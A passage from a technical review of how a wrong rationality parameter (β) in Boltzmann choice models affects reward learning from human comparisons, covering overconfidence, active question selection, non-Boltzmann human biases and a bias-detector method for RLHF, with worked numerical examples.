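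A learner can also be highly confident without being overconfident. The paper measures confidence by the entropy of the posterior, an idea it takes from *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020). Identifying overconfidence requires comparing the learner's entropy with that of an ideal learner that has the right model of the person, as *I Know What You Meant* does.

The paper studies a different mistake, about which actions a person is able to perform. Suppose someone wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but controls a robot arm poorly and spills most of it. A robot that overestimates her control may become certain that she wanted to spill the coffee, while one that underestimates it may, at worst, learn nothing. A β_model that is too high or too low has similar worst cases, but the paper's proofs assume a perfectly rational person and do not cover errors in β.

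The remaining proposition bounds the probability of a single mistaken choice. If the person picks an option whose true reward is Δ below the best, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β_model Δ). This is correct, and it explains the penalty in the eleven-question example. The paper also says that the likelihood decreases exponentially, but at low β the likelihood can rise with β. With options worth 10, 9 and 0, the probability of choosing the 9 is 33% at β = 0, 38% at 0.5 and 27% at 1. The bound also leaves out the person's correct answers and the competing reward functions. A competing function with the same gap on that question gets the same penalty, so the mistake does not favour it over the true one.

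### How the two errors compare

A more direct argument compares the learner's predictions with the person's actual answers. Let s = β_sim Δ be the person's log-odds of choosing the better option, and m = β_model Δ the log-odds that the learner predicts from the true reward function. On average, the mismatch costs the true function this much log-likelihood per answer:

$$D = \ln(1+e^{m}) - \ln(1+e^{s}) - \sigma(s)\,(m-s)$$

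D is the KL divergence between the person's answers and the learner's predictions. If the learner underestimates β, D is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from predicting 50/50 when the person always answers correctly. If the learner overestimates β, D can grow without limit, because the learner assigns each mistake a lower probability as β_model grows.

| Person's accuracy at this gap | β_model five times too low | Half the true value | Twice the true value | Five times too high |
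|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 0.070 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.769 |
| 88.1% | 0.195 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.827 |
| 99.3% | 0.280 | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

For a person who is right 73.1% of the time, overestimating β by a factor of two does three times as much harm as underestimating it by the same factor. For errors of a factor of five, it does eleven times as much. For a person who is right 99.3% of the time, underestimating β does more harm. With errors of a factor of two, the switch happens at an accuracy of about 97%. The advice to err low therefore suits people who make mistakes fairly often on the questions in use better than people who almost never do.

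The loss accumulates with every answer, so the learner with a fixed list of candidates, which assumed twice the true β, came to favour a rival by thousands to one after 100 answers. Assuming half the true β has a similar but weaker effect. If the true gap is 1, β_sim is 1 and β_model is 0.5, a rival reward function with a gap of 2 exactly compensates for the wrong β_model. After 100 answers, the rival typically leads by about 14 to 1. More answers to the same question increase its lead, so underestimating β can do more than slow the learner down.

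Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average of this divergence, where c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the parameters change. The proof assumes that c is positive for both the true and the assumed model. For a comparison between two options, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the better option. This curvature approaches zero when β_model is very low or very high, so the guarantee is weaker at both extremes.

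Hong and colleagues also prove that, when actions are continuous, any assumed model and dataset has an almost identical model of the person under which the squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. They construct this model by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. Changing β instead affects every choice in a regular way, so the result has little bearing on a wrong noise level.

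### What underestimation costs

A learner that underestimates β needs more answers before it acts. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's under one candidate reward function and 1 lower under the other, β_sim is 1, and the learner keeps asking until it assigns at least 95% probability to one candidate.

| β_model | Lead needed, in answers | Average number of questions | How often it is right | Its own estimate |
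|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 32 | over 99.99% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% |

The cautious learner asks 26 more questions than the matched one. The additional accuracy may be worth having, but it goes well beyond the 95% the designer asked for. The overconfident learner stops after the first answer and is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

If the number of questions is limited, a low β_model instead lets the prior dominate the result. Suppose the prior favours B by 20 to 1, and a person with β_sim = 1 picks A in 15 of 20 comparisons. With β_model = 1, the learner then favours A by about 1,100 to 1. With β_model = 0.2, it still favours B by 2.7 to 1. Underestimating β is cautious only if the prior is neutral or the designer has good reason to trust it.

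### When to err low

Statisticians have a related remedy for models that may be wrong. They raise the likelihood to a power η below 1 so that each observation counts for less. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) studied regressions that assumed equal noise everywhere when the noise actually varied. As the data grew, the posterior shifted towards increasingly complex models. Learning η from the data fixed this. In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026), a similar exponent tends to 1 when the model is right, which restores the ordinary likelihood, and to a smaller number when the model is wrong.

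This theory supports giving answers less weight when the model is doubtful, but lowering β is not always equivalent to that. In the 6–4 example the two are identical. In the eleven-question example, raising the likelihood at β_model = 3 to the power 1/6 reduces the odds for H2 from 129:1 to about 2.2:1, and no positive power would put H1 ahead. Lowering β_model to 0.5 does put H1 ahead, because it changes how surprising the mistake is relative to the right answers.

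Erring toward a low β makes most sense when people make a noticeable number of mistakes, more questions are easy to ask, and acting on the wrong reward function would be hard to undo. It makes less sense when the prior is strong, only a few questions can be asked, or the answers are nearly perfect. When only some answers are doubtful, a designer can lower β for just those answers, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does, and give the rest their full weight.

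The size of the reduction should depend on how uncertain β is. For the person whose calibration gave β = 0.85, averaging over the plausible values of β implied that answers to questions with a gap of 4 were about 90% reliable. A single β of 0.55 gives the same reliability, so a designer who cannot average could use roughly two-thirds of the estimate for questions with that gap. With several hundred calibration answers, the designer would have little reason to reduce the estimate.

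## What a wrong noise level does to the choice of questions

In most of the examples so far, someone other than the learner chose the questions. In active learning, the learner chooses them itself, so that it needs fewer answers. The usual rule is to ask the question with the highest information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wrote it in a form that uses only predicted answers:

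$$\text{Information gain} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_r[P(\text{answer} \mid r)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(P(\text{answer} \mid r))\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a question with two possible answers, it is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the entropy of the answer after the learner averages its predictions over its posterior. The second is the average entropy of the answer once the reward function is known, which is high when the person would be close to guessing. The best question is therefore one for which the candidate reward functions make firm but different predictions.

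All of these probabilities come from the choice model, so the learner needs β_model to calculate them. It uses β_model again to interpret the answer. A wrong value can lead it to ask a poor question and then give the answer too much or too little weight.

### Why near-ties can look informative

Suppose two equally likely reward functions agree on the size of every gap but disagree on its sign. The average prediction is always 50/50, so the first term is 1 bit, and only the second depends on β_model. The table gives the information gain in bits.

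| | Gap 0.2 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β_model = 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.007 |
| β_model = 1 | 0.007 | 0.47 |
| β_model = 20 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

If the person's β is 1, the middle row is correct. She picks the better option only 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, so a learner with the right β would need about 136 such answers on average to become 95% sure of the reward function. When the gap is 2, it would need two or three. A learner that assumes β = 20 predicts that she will be right 98% of the time even when the gap is 0.2, so it values the two questions almost equally.

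That learner still slightly prefers the wide gap, but another small difference between the questions can reverse its choice. Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions. A question with a gap of 0.2 splits them two against two, and a question with a gap of 2 splits them three against one. With β_model = 20, the learner values these questions at 0.87 and 0.81 bits, so it asks the first. Their correct values are 0.007 and 0.37 bits, which makes the first about fifty times less informative than the second. The learner then treats the answer as evidence of 55 to 1, when 1.2 to 1 would be right, and so assigns 98% probability to a conclusion that is wrong 45% of the time.

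If the learner used β = 20 only to choose questions and the correct β to interpret the answers, it would avoid this false confidence. But it would remain almost as uncertain as before, so it would ask the same near-tie question again. Houlsby and colleagues note that methods that leave out the second term of the formula can similarly keep asking about cases where the answers are mostly noise. Overestimating β has a similar effect on selection, because the second term shrinks towards zero as β_model grows.

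*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. The robot considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, so it asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question divides the possibilities in half, but she can hardly tell the options apart. The robot chooses its questions by volume removal, a popular alternative to information gain. The paper proves that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Information gain scores that question zero.

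They compared the two rules in studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. In all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions easier. Participants judged the results only on the simulated tasks, where they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

However, information gain avoids hard questions only if β_model is accurate enough to predict which questions are hard. If β_model is high enough, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 is treated as easy. The main choice model in *Asking Easy Questions* implicitly sets β to 1, with features scaled to have a variance of 1 and simulated people's weights scaled to length 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the gap between two random options then has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A person with β = 1 picks the better option 80% of the time at that gap, so the default is plausible in these units.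 Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the person limits their approach.

Underestimating β usually does less harm to the choice between questions. At low β_model, information gain grows roughly with the square of the gap, so the learner favours wide gaps even when most reward functions agree on the answer. Suppose the true β is 1, the learner assumes 0.1, and eight reward functions are equally likely. The learner prefers a question with a gap of 10, on which one function disagrees with the other seven, to a question with a gap of 3 that splits them evenly. The first question yields 0.54 bits on average and the second 0.72, so the learner loses a quarter of the information it could have gained.

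Underestimating β can do more damage when the learner also decides when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner using their method should stop once no question's information gain exceeds its cost. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose each question costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits. A learner with β_model = 0.1 would never ask about the gap of 2, because it expects 0.007 bits from a question that actually yields 0.47. A learner with β_model = 20 would make the opposite mistake and ask about the near-tie, even though that question yields less information than it costs.

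The assumed form of the noise, as well as its level, affects which questions the learner chooses. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) represents a person's taste as a point in space and assumes they prefer items closer to it. With a constant noise parameter, the learner favours pairs of items that are far apart. Dividing the parameter by the distance between the items removes this tendency, because the predicted answers no longer depend on that distance.

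A learner that is unsure of β can account for this uncertainty when it chooses questions. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the formula that averages over nuisance parameters such as β. In the example with four reward functions, a learner that gives equal probability to β = 1 and β = 20 values the near-tie at 0.21 bits and the wide gap at 0.53, so it asks the better question. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), an active learner infers a flexible noise model, a mixture of normal distributions, together with the person's preferences. The simulated answers have logistic noise, which the learner has to approximate with this mixture.

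### Choosing between types of feedback

A learner can also use information gain to decide what type of feedback to request. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the learner could ask for a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop. The researchers first gave the simulated person the same β for all three and calculated the information gain of the best question of each type. Demonstrations were the most informative type at high β but were less informative than comparisons at low β.

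This is surprising, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths and a comparison is a choice between two. The paper explains it with a toy problem in which a few extreme options reveal a lot about the reward function and a larger number of moderate options reveal less. A noisy demonstrator often picks a moderate option because there are more of them. A comparison can instead offer two extreme options. But the learner may pick two options between which the person is indifferent, whereas a reliable demonstrator shows what she cares about. In the paper's example, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons at around β = 1.

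The researchers then gave each type of feedback its own β and compared four learners. Each learner selected questions using either the correct β values or a single default, and inferred the reward function from the answers using either the correct values or the default.

| Default β | True β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops | Where the correct β mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 10 and 1 | Mainly in selection |
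| 10 | 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | Mainly in inference |
| Too high for every type | Highest for comparisons | In both |

In the first case, the person's β is a hundred times higher for comparisons than for demonstrations, but the default leaves out this difference. With the correct values, the learner asks for comparisons. The default of 1 underestimates β when the learner interprets those comparisons, but this does relatively little harm.

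In the second case, the learner mostly asks for demonstrations even with the default β, and these are the most reliable type. Using the correct β to select questions therefore changes little. But the default is ten times too high for demonstrations, so the learner gives them too much weight. In the third case, the learner needs the correct β values to choose comparisons, and if it then interprets them with the default, it also overestimates their reliability.

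Which step matters more therefore depends on whether the wrong β changes what the learner asks for, and on whether it is too high or too low for the answers the learner gets. The experiments used large errors, by factors of 10 to 100 for most types of feedback, so they give little evidence about small ones. In the paper's study with seven people, fitting β helped most clearly when the learner chose the type of feedback, but the fitted values changed both steps at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two steps.

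### When the error affects only selection

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their method tolerated errors in β well. Their learner chooses both a question and one of several teachers to answer it. It uses D-optimal design, which aims to make the region of plausible reward weights as small as possible. If z is the difference between the two options' features and p is the predicted probability of one answer, an answer adds this much to the learner's information matrix:

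$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

The learner picks the question and teacher that most increase the matrix's determinant. The term p(1 − p) shrinks as answers become more predictable, so the teacher with the highest β is not always the most informative.

Liu and colleagues gave 20 simulated teachers a separate β for each of five kinds of question, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. To test robustness, they added a random amount, up to 1, 2 or 3 depending on the condition, to the β values that the learner used to choose questions. They report that the regret of the resulting policy remained stable in all three conditions.

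This result is compatible with the earlier ablation, mainly because Liu and colleagues changed β only in the selection step. The learner still interpreted each answer using the teacher's true β, so a poor choice of question or teacher could waste an answer but not make the learner misjudge its reliability.

The altered values also preserved much of the information about which teachers were reliable. If the learner always asked the teacher with the highest assumed β for that kind of question, the chosen teacher's true β would average 1.90 with the correct values and 1.66 with a random amount of up to 3 added to each. A teacher picked at random would average 1. The default in the ablation, by contrast, erased every difference between the types of feedback.

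The simulated questions also gave the learner few chances to confuse easy questions with hard ones. The paper's formulas imply an average reward gap of about 0.26, at which a teacher with β = 1 would be right just 57% of the time. When most questions are near-ties, p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of one quarter, so how questions rank for a given teacher depends mostly on the questions' features, and an error in β has little effect on the ranking.

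Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, give a more general reason why errors in inference matter so much. They simulated data from a quadratic curve and let the learner choose where to measure it. Selective measurement biased the estimates when the learner's model was a straight line, but not when the model could represent a quadratic. The bias was larger for models further from the truth and smaller for models that assumed more noise. The same patterns appeared in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

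Similarly, when the earlier learner with weights of length 1 used the wrong β_model, questions about speed alone distorted its weight for smoothness. An active learner that concentrates on one feature therefore depends more on having the right noise model for inference.

Liu and colleagues test robustness only to overestimates of β. They warn that even small errors in β can change the selection when the leading candidates have similar scores. When they apply the method to real annotators, they first estimate β from existing answers and then treat the estimates as fixed. Any error in these estimates would then affect inference as well as selection, a case their test did not examine.

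### A separate β for each feature

A person may also pay attention to some features of the options and ignore others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, represent this by giving each feature its own β in each question. If w_l is the weight of feature l, and φ_l(A) and φ_l(B) are its values for the two options, the log-odds of choosing A are

$$\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)]$$

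A feature with β_l = 0 has no effect on the answer. The learner uses the β_l values both to calculate information gain and to interpret answers.

Merker and colleagues apply the model to a robot that has learned little from demonstrations about certain features, such as how far to keep a coffee mug from a laptop. Their method discards what little the robot learned about those features and starts with a flat prior for their weights, which directs the questions towards them. The robot can also tell the person to focus on those features when she answers, in which case the learner sets β to zero for all the others.

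The simulated person obeyed this instruction exactly, so her attention matched the learner's model. Without instructions, the average reward after five questions was 13.0% higher with the new prior than with standard active learning. The instructions had mixed results. With one poorly taught feature, performance under the new prior rose and then fell as the robot asked more questions. Merker and colleagues explain that answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others. The learner kept the length of its weight vector to at most 1, so as the weight on that feature grew, the other weights shrank.

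They then tested the method with 12 people. Each person answered ten questions per task on two tasks under four conditions. The new prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. People also found the questions easier with the instruction. This is evidence that the method can work outside a matched simulation. However, the researchers told participants what the robot's objectives were and gave the learner the correct list of poorly taught features.

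The study does not show that people told to focus on one feature ignore the others. Suppose option A is better than B by 2 for distance from the laptop but worse by 3 for distance from a person, with β = 1 for any feature the respondent considers. Someone who follows the instruction to focus on the laptop picks A 88% of the time, while someone who weighs both features picks it 27% of the time. The learner would treat the second respondent's answers as evidence that she wants the mug near the laptop. It would also have no basis for avoiding this pair, because in its model the other feature has no effect on her answers. One participant reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without being told which to focus on.

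## When human errors do not follow the Boltzmann form

With any positive β, the Boltzmann model implies that a person picks the better option more than half the time on every question, and makes the most mistakes when the options are nearly tied. A person with a systematic bias may instead usually pick the worse option, even when it is much worse, and then no value of β_model will give the learner the right answer.

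### When most answers are biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* illustrates this with the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken, a philosophy graduate and concerned about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

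Suppose three of every four answers are B, and the learner considers two equally likely reward functions, one with B ahead by 1 and the other with A ahead by 1. As with the person whose ten answers split 6–4, β_model affects only the learner's confidence. After four answers, the learner's odds that B is ahead are 1.2 to 1 at β_model = 0.1 and 7.4 to 1 at β_model = 1. After forty answers in the same proportion, the odds at β_model = 0.1 also reach 7.4 to 1.

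A learner that can rescale its rewards fits a reward gap of ln(3)/β_model, which favours B at every positive β_model. At β_model = 0, the answers have no effect on the learned rewards. A negative value would favour A here, but it would also reverse the preferences learned from all the questions that people get right. Adding a lapse rate below one half doesn't help, because the model still gives the better option a probability above one half.

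The answers alone may not reveal the bias, because a consistent bias can look like a preference. Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing a chatbot reply equal its advantage in true reward, plus 0.5 for every hundred words by which it is longer. A learner with β_model = 1 will infer that she values each extra hundred words at 0.5. Its reward function will predict the probabilities of her future answers correctly, but a chatbot trained on it would give up almost 2 units of true reward to make a reply four hundred words longer.

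### Known irrationalities can be informative

A learner can allow for a person's bias if it has a correct model of that bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied how much this helps, using simulated demonstrations rather than comparisons. The simulated people plan with the Bellman update, a rule that values each situation by the immediate reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows. Each type of irrationality changes one part of that rule.

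| Irrationality | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The person favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one |
| Short-sightedness | She discounts the future too heavily or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Optimism or pessimism | She overestimates the probability of good or bad outcomes |
| Illusion of control | She treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Extremal bias | She cares about the most rewarding moment and not the total |
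| Prospect bias | She weighs losses and gains differently, and large amounts less than proportionally |

In 20 small random environments, a learner that knew the type and degree of irrationality watched up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs about 64 possible reward functions. For every type except prospect bias, it learned more from 30 actions under at least one setting than from 30 perfectly rational actions. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each type after seeing the results, and many other settings made inference worse. A known irrationality can therefore be informative, but the experiment doesn't show that people's actual irrationalities usually are.

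Their driving example shows how this can happen. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the learner has to infer which of four weights she puts on speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges the same way whatever the weight, so the learner gives the true weight a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. If she plans only three steps ahead, she swerves off the road to overtake when the weight is high enough and merges otherwise. The learner then typically gives the true weight a probability of about 50%.

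Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann noise can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality, because only a person who makes mistakes reveals the size of a reward gap. The proof assumes that the learner has the person's exact error rate, which can take a lot of data to estimate. A person with β = 1 errs 0.67% of the time when the gap is 5 and 0.25% of the time when it is 6, so the learner would need over a thousand choices to tell the two gaps apart with odds of about 20 to 1.

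When the learner instead treated every irrational person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could do worse than a learner that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Using the wrong model harmed learning much more than the irrationalities did when the learner modelled them correctly. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon, and the learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

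In many cases, a learner that modelled the right type of human irrationality but the wrong degree still beat one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, heavy discounting and a short planning horizon.

However, this comparison fixed the Boltzmann learner's β at 10, so it combines the effects of assuming the wrong kind of error and possibly the wrong noise level. At β = 0 the learner would have kept its prior, so a low enough β would have avoided most of the damage, though the learner would also have learned little. Measuring how much of the harm comes from the form of the model requires a comparison that uses the best β for the Boltzmann learner.

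### What a fitted β can absorb

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* ran that test in its coloured gridworlds. The simulated people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but they acted on values distorted by a bias. The default learner again assumed β = 1, so it modelled the random part of their behaviour correctly. This time the oracle knew the exact bias.

With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for short-sighted people and for people with extremal bias. It made no real difference for optimism and pessimism, where regret rose as the bias grew stronger. Even where fitting helped, the oracle often did much better. But the gap to the oracle was small for people with both short-sightedness and extremal bias. Their normalised regret was 0.37 with the default learner, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the oracle. The standard errors were around 0.1, so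 the fitted learner and the oracle are hard to distinguish.

A fitted β can correct for a bias that shrinks all reward gaps by a similar factor. In the earlier example of B-Pref's short-sighted teacher, discounting shrank the gap to about a fifth, so a β five times lower would predict the same answers. But short-sightedness can also reverse a preference. Suppose path A earns 1 immediately and path B earns 3 after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, B's reward is discounted to 0.32, so a person with β = 1 picks A 66% of the time. No positive β predicts a majority for A from the undiscounted rewards, because B's is higher by 2.

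The researchers also calculated the best-fitting β with unlimited demonstrations, separately for each reward function. It was nearly the same across reward functions for simulated short-sighted people, but it varied for simulated optimists. For the optimists, a β calibrated on one reward function therefore transferred poorly to another. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, the simulated person did not behave much like a Boltzmann-rational person with any of the sampled reward functions.

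A designer can test the Boltzmann assumption by calibrating on several assigned reward functions and checking whether the fitted β changes by more than sampling error. A stable β is only weak reassurance, though. With a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, yet the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle. Every candidate reward function fitted about equally well, so the learner could not use the fit to identify the true one.

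For comparisons, the paper simulated only short-sightedness. Even the oracle could recover the reward only for a narrow range of discount factors, but within that range fitting β helped substantially. For emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. The paper notes that a mistaken belief about how actions turn out affects demonstrations, which require planning, but not a comparison of two finished paths. A designer who suspects that people are optimistic can therefore avoid some of the effects by asking for comparisons. The paper also warns against forcing all human behaviour into the Boltzmann model.

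### How much a small error in the model can matter

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. Hong and colleagues prove two theorems showing that it can under some conditions and cannot under others.

The pessimistic theorem covers continuous actions and lets an adversary change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. Her θ is near 0, but she has a strong, peculiar attraction to a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees her pick 1 and wrongly concludes that θ is near 1. Because the interval is tiny, her overall behaviour is almost identical to the learner's model. The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one, so it does not depend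 on an unlucky sample.

The construction doesn't carry over to a choice between two options, which has no tiny interval to contain the difference. A large change in the probability of an answer is therefore also a large change in the model. Hong and colleagues consider the scenario unlikely in practice.

The optimistic theorem is the one that limits the squared error in the reward parameters to 2/c times the average KL divergence D. With plenty of data, the reason is short. No setting of the parameters can predict the person's choices better than her own probabilities do, so the best-fitting parameters beat the true ones by at most D in average log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood falls away from its peak at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature c, then

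$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le D$$

where θ̃ is the learner's estimate and θ* is the truth. Multiplying both sides by 2/c gives the bound.

The theorem requires that a learner with the right model would recover a unique, correct answer from the data, so the bound covers only the extra error from using the wrong model. It also requires the model to be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least c everywhere as the parameters change. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an ordinary counterexample, a small grid where moving up is best when the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between.

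They require this curvature of both the person and the learner's model, although the short argument above uses only the learner's. A Bradley–Terry learner whose reward is a weighted sum of features has this curvature if the weights are bounded and the questions vary every feature, but one whose reward is a neural network generally doesn't.

The learner can still prefer the wrong option when the bound holds. Suppose A is truly ahead by 1, β_model is 1, and 75% of answers favour B. The learner infers that B is ahead by 1.10, so the squared error is 4.4. D is 0.50 and the smallest curvature between the two gaps is 0.19, which gives a bound of 5.3, above the actual error.

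For specific biases, Hong and colleagues derive a further bound that grows in proportion to the size of the bias, but it can be very loose. In a gridworld like theirs, with five actions and rewards of up to 4, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.9. The formula then limits the divergence to 1,600. The unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9 in any case, and the bound adds information only if c is above about 356.

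The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The same held when a program trained to imitate ten real players served as the true person and the learner's model was moved towards it step by step. The learner had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results are weaker evidence about rewards with many parameters.

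### Judging the outcome or the decisions

A learner can also model the noise correctly but be wrong about what people are judging. The standard model assumes that people compare clips of behaviour by the total reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues give the example of one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the impact, but most people would probably prefer the second.

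They propose that people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. They call this the clip's regret, which is different from the regret of acting on a learned reward function. If actions have certain outcomes, it is

$$\text{clip regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{total reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where V* is the most reward that anyone could still earn from that point. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50/50 split. The clip regrets are 0 and 4, so with β = 1 the alternative predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time. It keeps the Boltzmann form, including β, and changes only the quantity inside it.

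The change also affects what a learner can find out. When answers depend on total reward, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between two equally long clips that don't reach the goal. From such comparisons, a learner can't tell a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1, although finishing quickly is best under the first and never finishing is best under the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on clip regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They also prove that this can fail for answers based on total reward, for example when attempts at a task can differ in length.

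People also compared clips from a grid world. Clip regret predicted their answers better than total reward did, and learning with it produced behaviour that matched people's interests more closely. This is evidence for the regret model in tasks that people understand well. The model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less plausible for beginners. It also assumes that they judge the decision separately from luck, so they would call a lottery ticket a bad purchase even if it won. The learner also has to recompute or approximate V* whenever its reward estimate changes.

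Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model. In one experiment they showed people each clip's calculated total reward or regret, in another they trained people to judge by one of these quantities, and in a third they changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought answers close to the chosen model. Changing the wording had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

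Only the training and the wording could work in practice, since nobody can display the total reward when the reward function is unknown. Training also transferred poorly to a new task, where people's answers did not conform to one of the models at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this may be due to fatigue. A designer would probably have to train annotators on the task they will judge. This matters little for most chatbot data, because people usually compare single replies, where the models make nearly the same predictions.

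### Setting β with a bias detector

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the logistic formula but gives every answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen reply reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(t-D_i))}$$

On the larger of its two datasets, CogBias, the threshold t was 0.4 and the steepness k was 30. A bias score of 0.3 gives β = 0.95, 0.4 gives 0.5, and 0.6 gives 0.002, so answers that the detector scores above 0.5 have almost no effect on what the learner infers.

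CogBias has about 29,000 usable test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each into a choice between a correct reply and a biased one. They simulated annotators' labels by marking the biased reply as preferred in three of every four copies of a question. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how often that model gave the correct answer to new questions.

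The language model was right 42.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 67.6% of the time after fine-tuning with the detector's β values. After fine-tuning with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with random values, it was right only about 1.7% of the time. The Linda example predicts this failure for every fixed value, since a constant β cannot overturn a 3-to-1 majority. Fine-tuning then increases the error rate, because a model that maximises reward learns to give the majority's answer almost every time instead of three times in four.

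The researchers also varied the share of biased labels.

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct with β = 1 | Correct with the detector's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the method. Scores on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, did not change significantly. On the smaller dataset, BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed values. The method's score was 8.3 percentage points higher than the score without fine-tuning, but with only 21 test questions the improvement was not statistically significant.

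These gains depend on the detector's accuracy. On CogBias it identified the more biased reply 82.2% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its scores where it was consistently wrong. They also used labelled validation data to help choose k and t. The method beat the fixed β by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four where it was less than 55% accurate.

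The researchers argue that the method tolerates a poor detector. They added noise to the scores until accuracy fell to 57%, and found that the average benefit when the detector was right still exceeded the average damage when it was wrong. But they only recalculated the β values without training new models, so the results for individual biases are better evidence.

At a gap of zero, each label pulls the learned gap towards its own choice with a strength proportional to its β, and the learned gap ends up favouring the side with the stronger total pull. To outweigh a 3-to-1 majority of biased answers, the correct answer therefore needs a β more than three times as high as that of each biased answer. Because k is steep, a small difference in the detector's scores is enough. If the scores of the two replies add up to one, 0.52 for the biased reply and 0.48 for the correct one are sufficient.

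### Noise model or outside information

The method adjusts β, but it isn't really a model of noise. A noise model gives the probability of each possible answer before the person chooses, and these must add up to 100%. Suppose the correct reply is better by 2, with a bias score of 0.2 for the correct reply and 0.8 for the biased one. If the person picks the correct reply, the formula gives that choice a probability of 88%. If they pick the biased reply, β is almost zero and that choice gets 50%. The two probabilities add up to 138%, so no person could answer this way.

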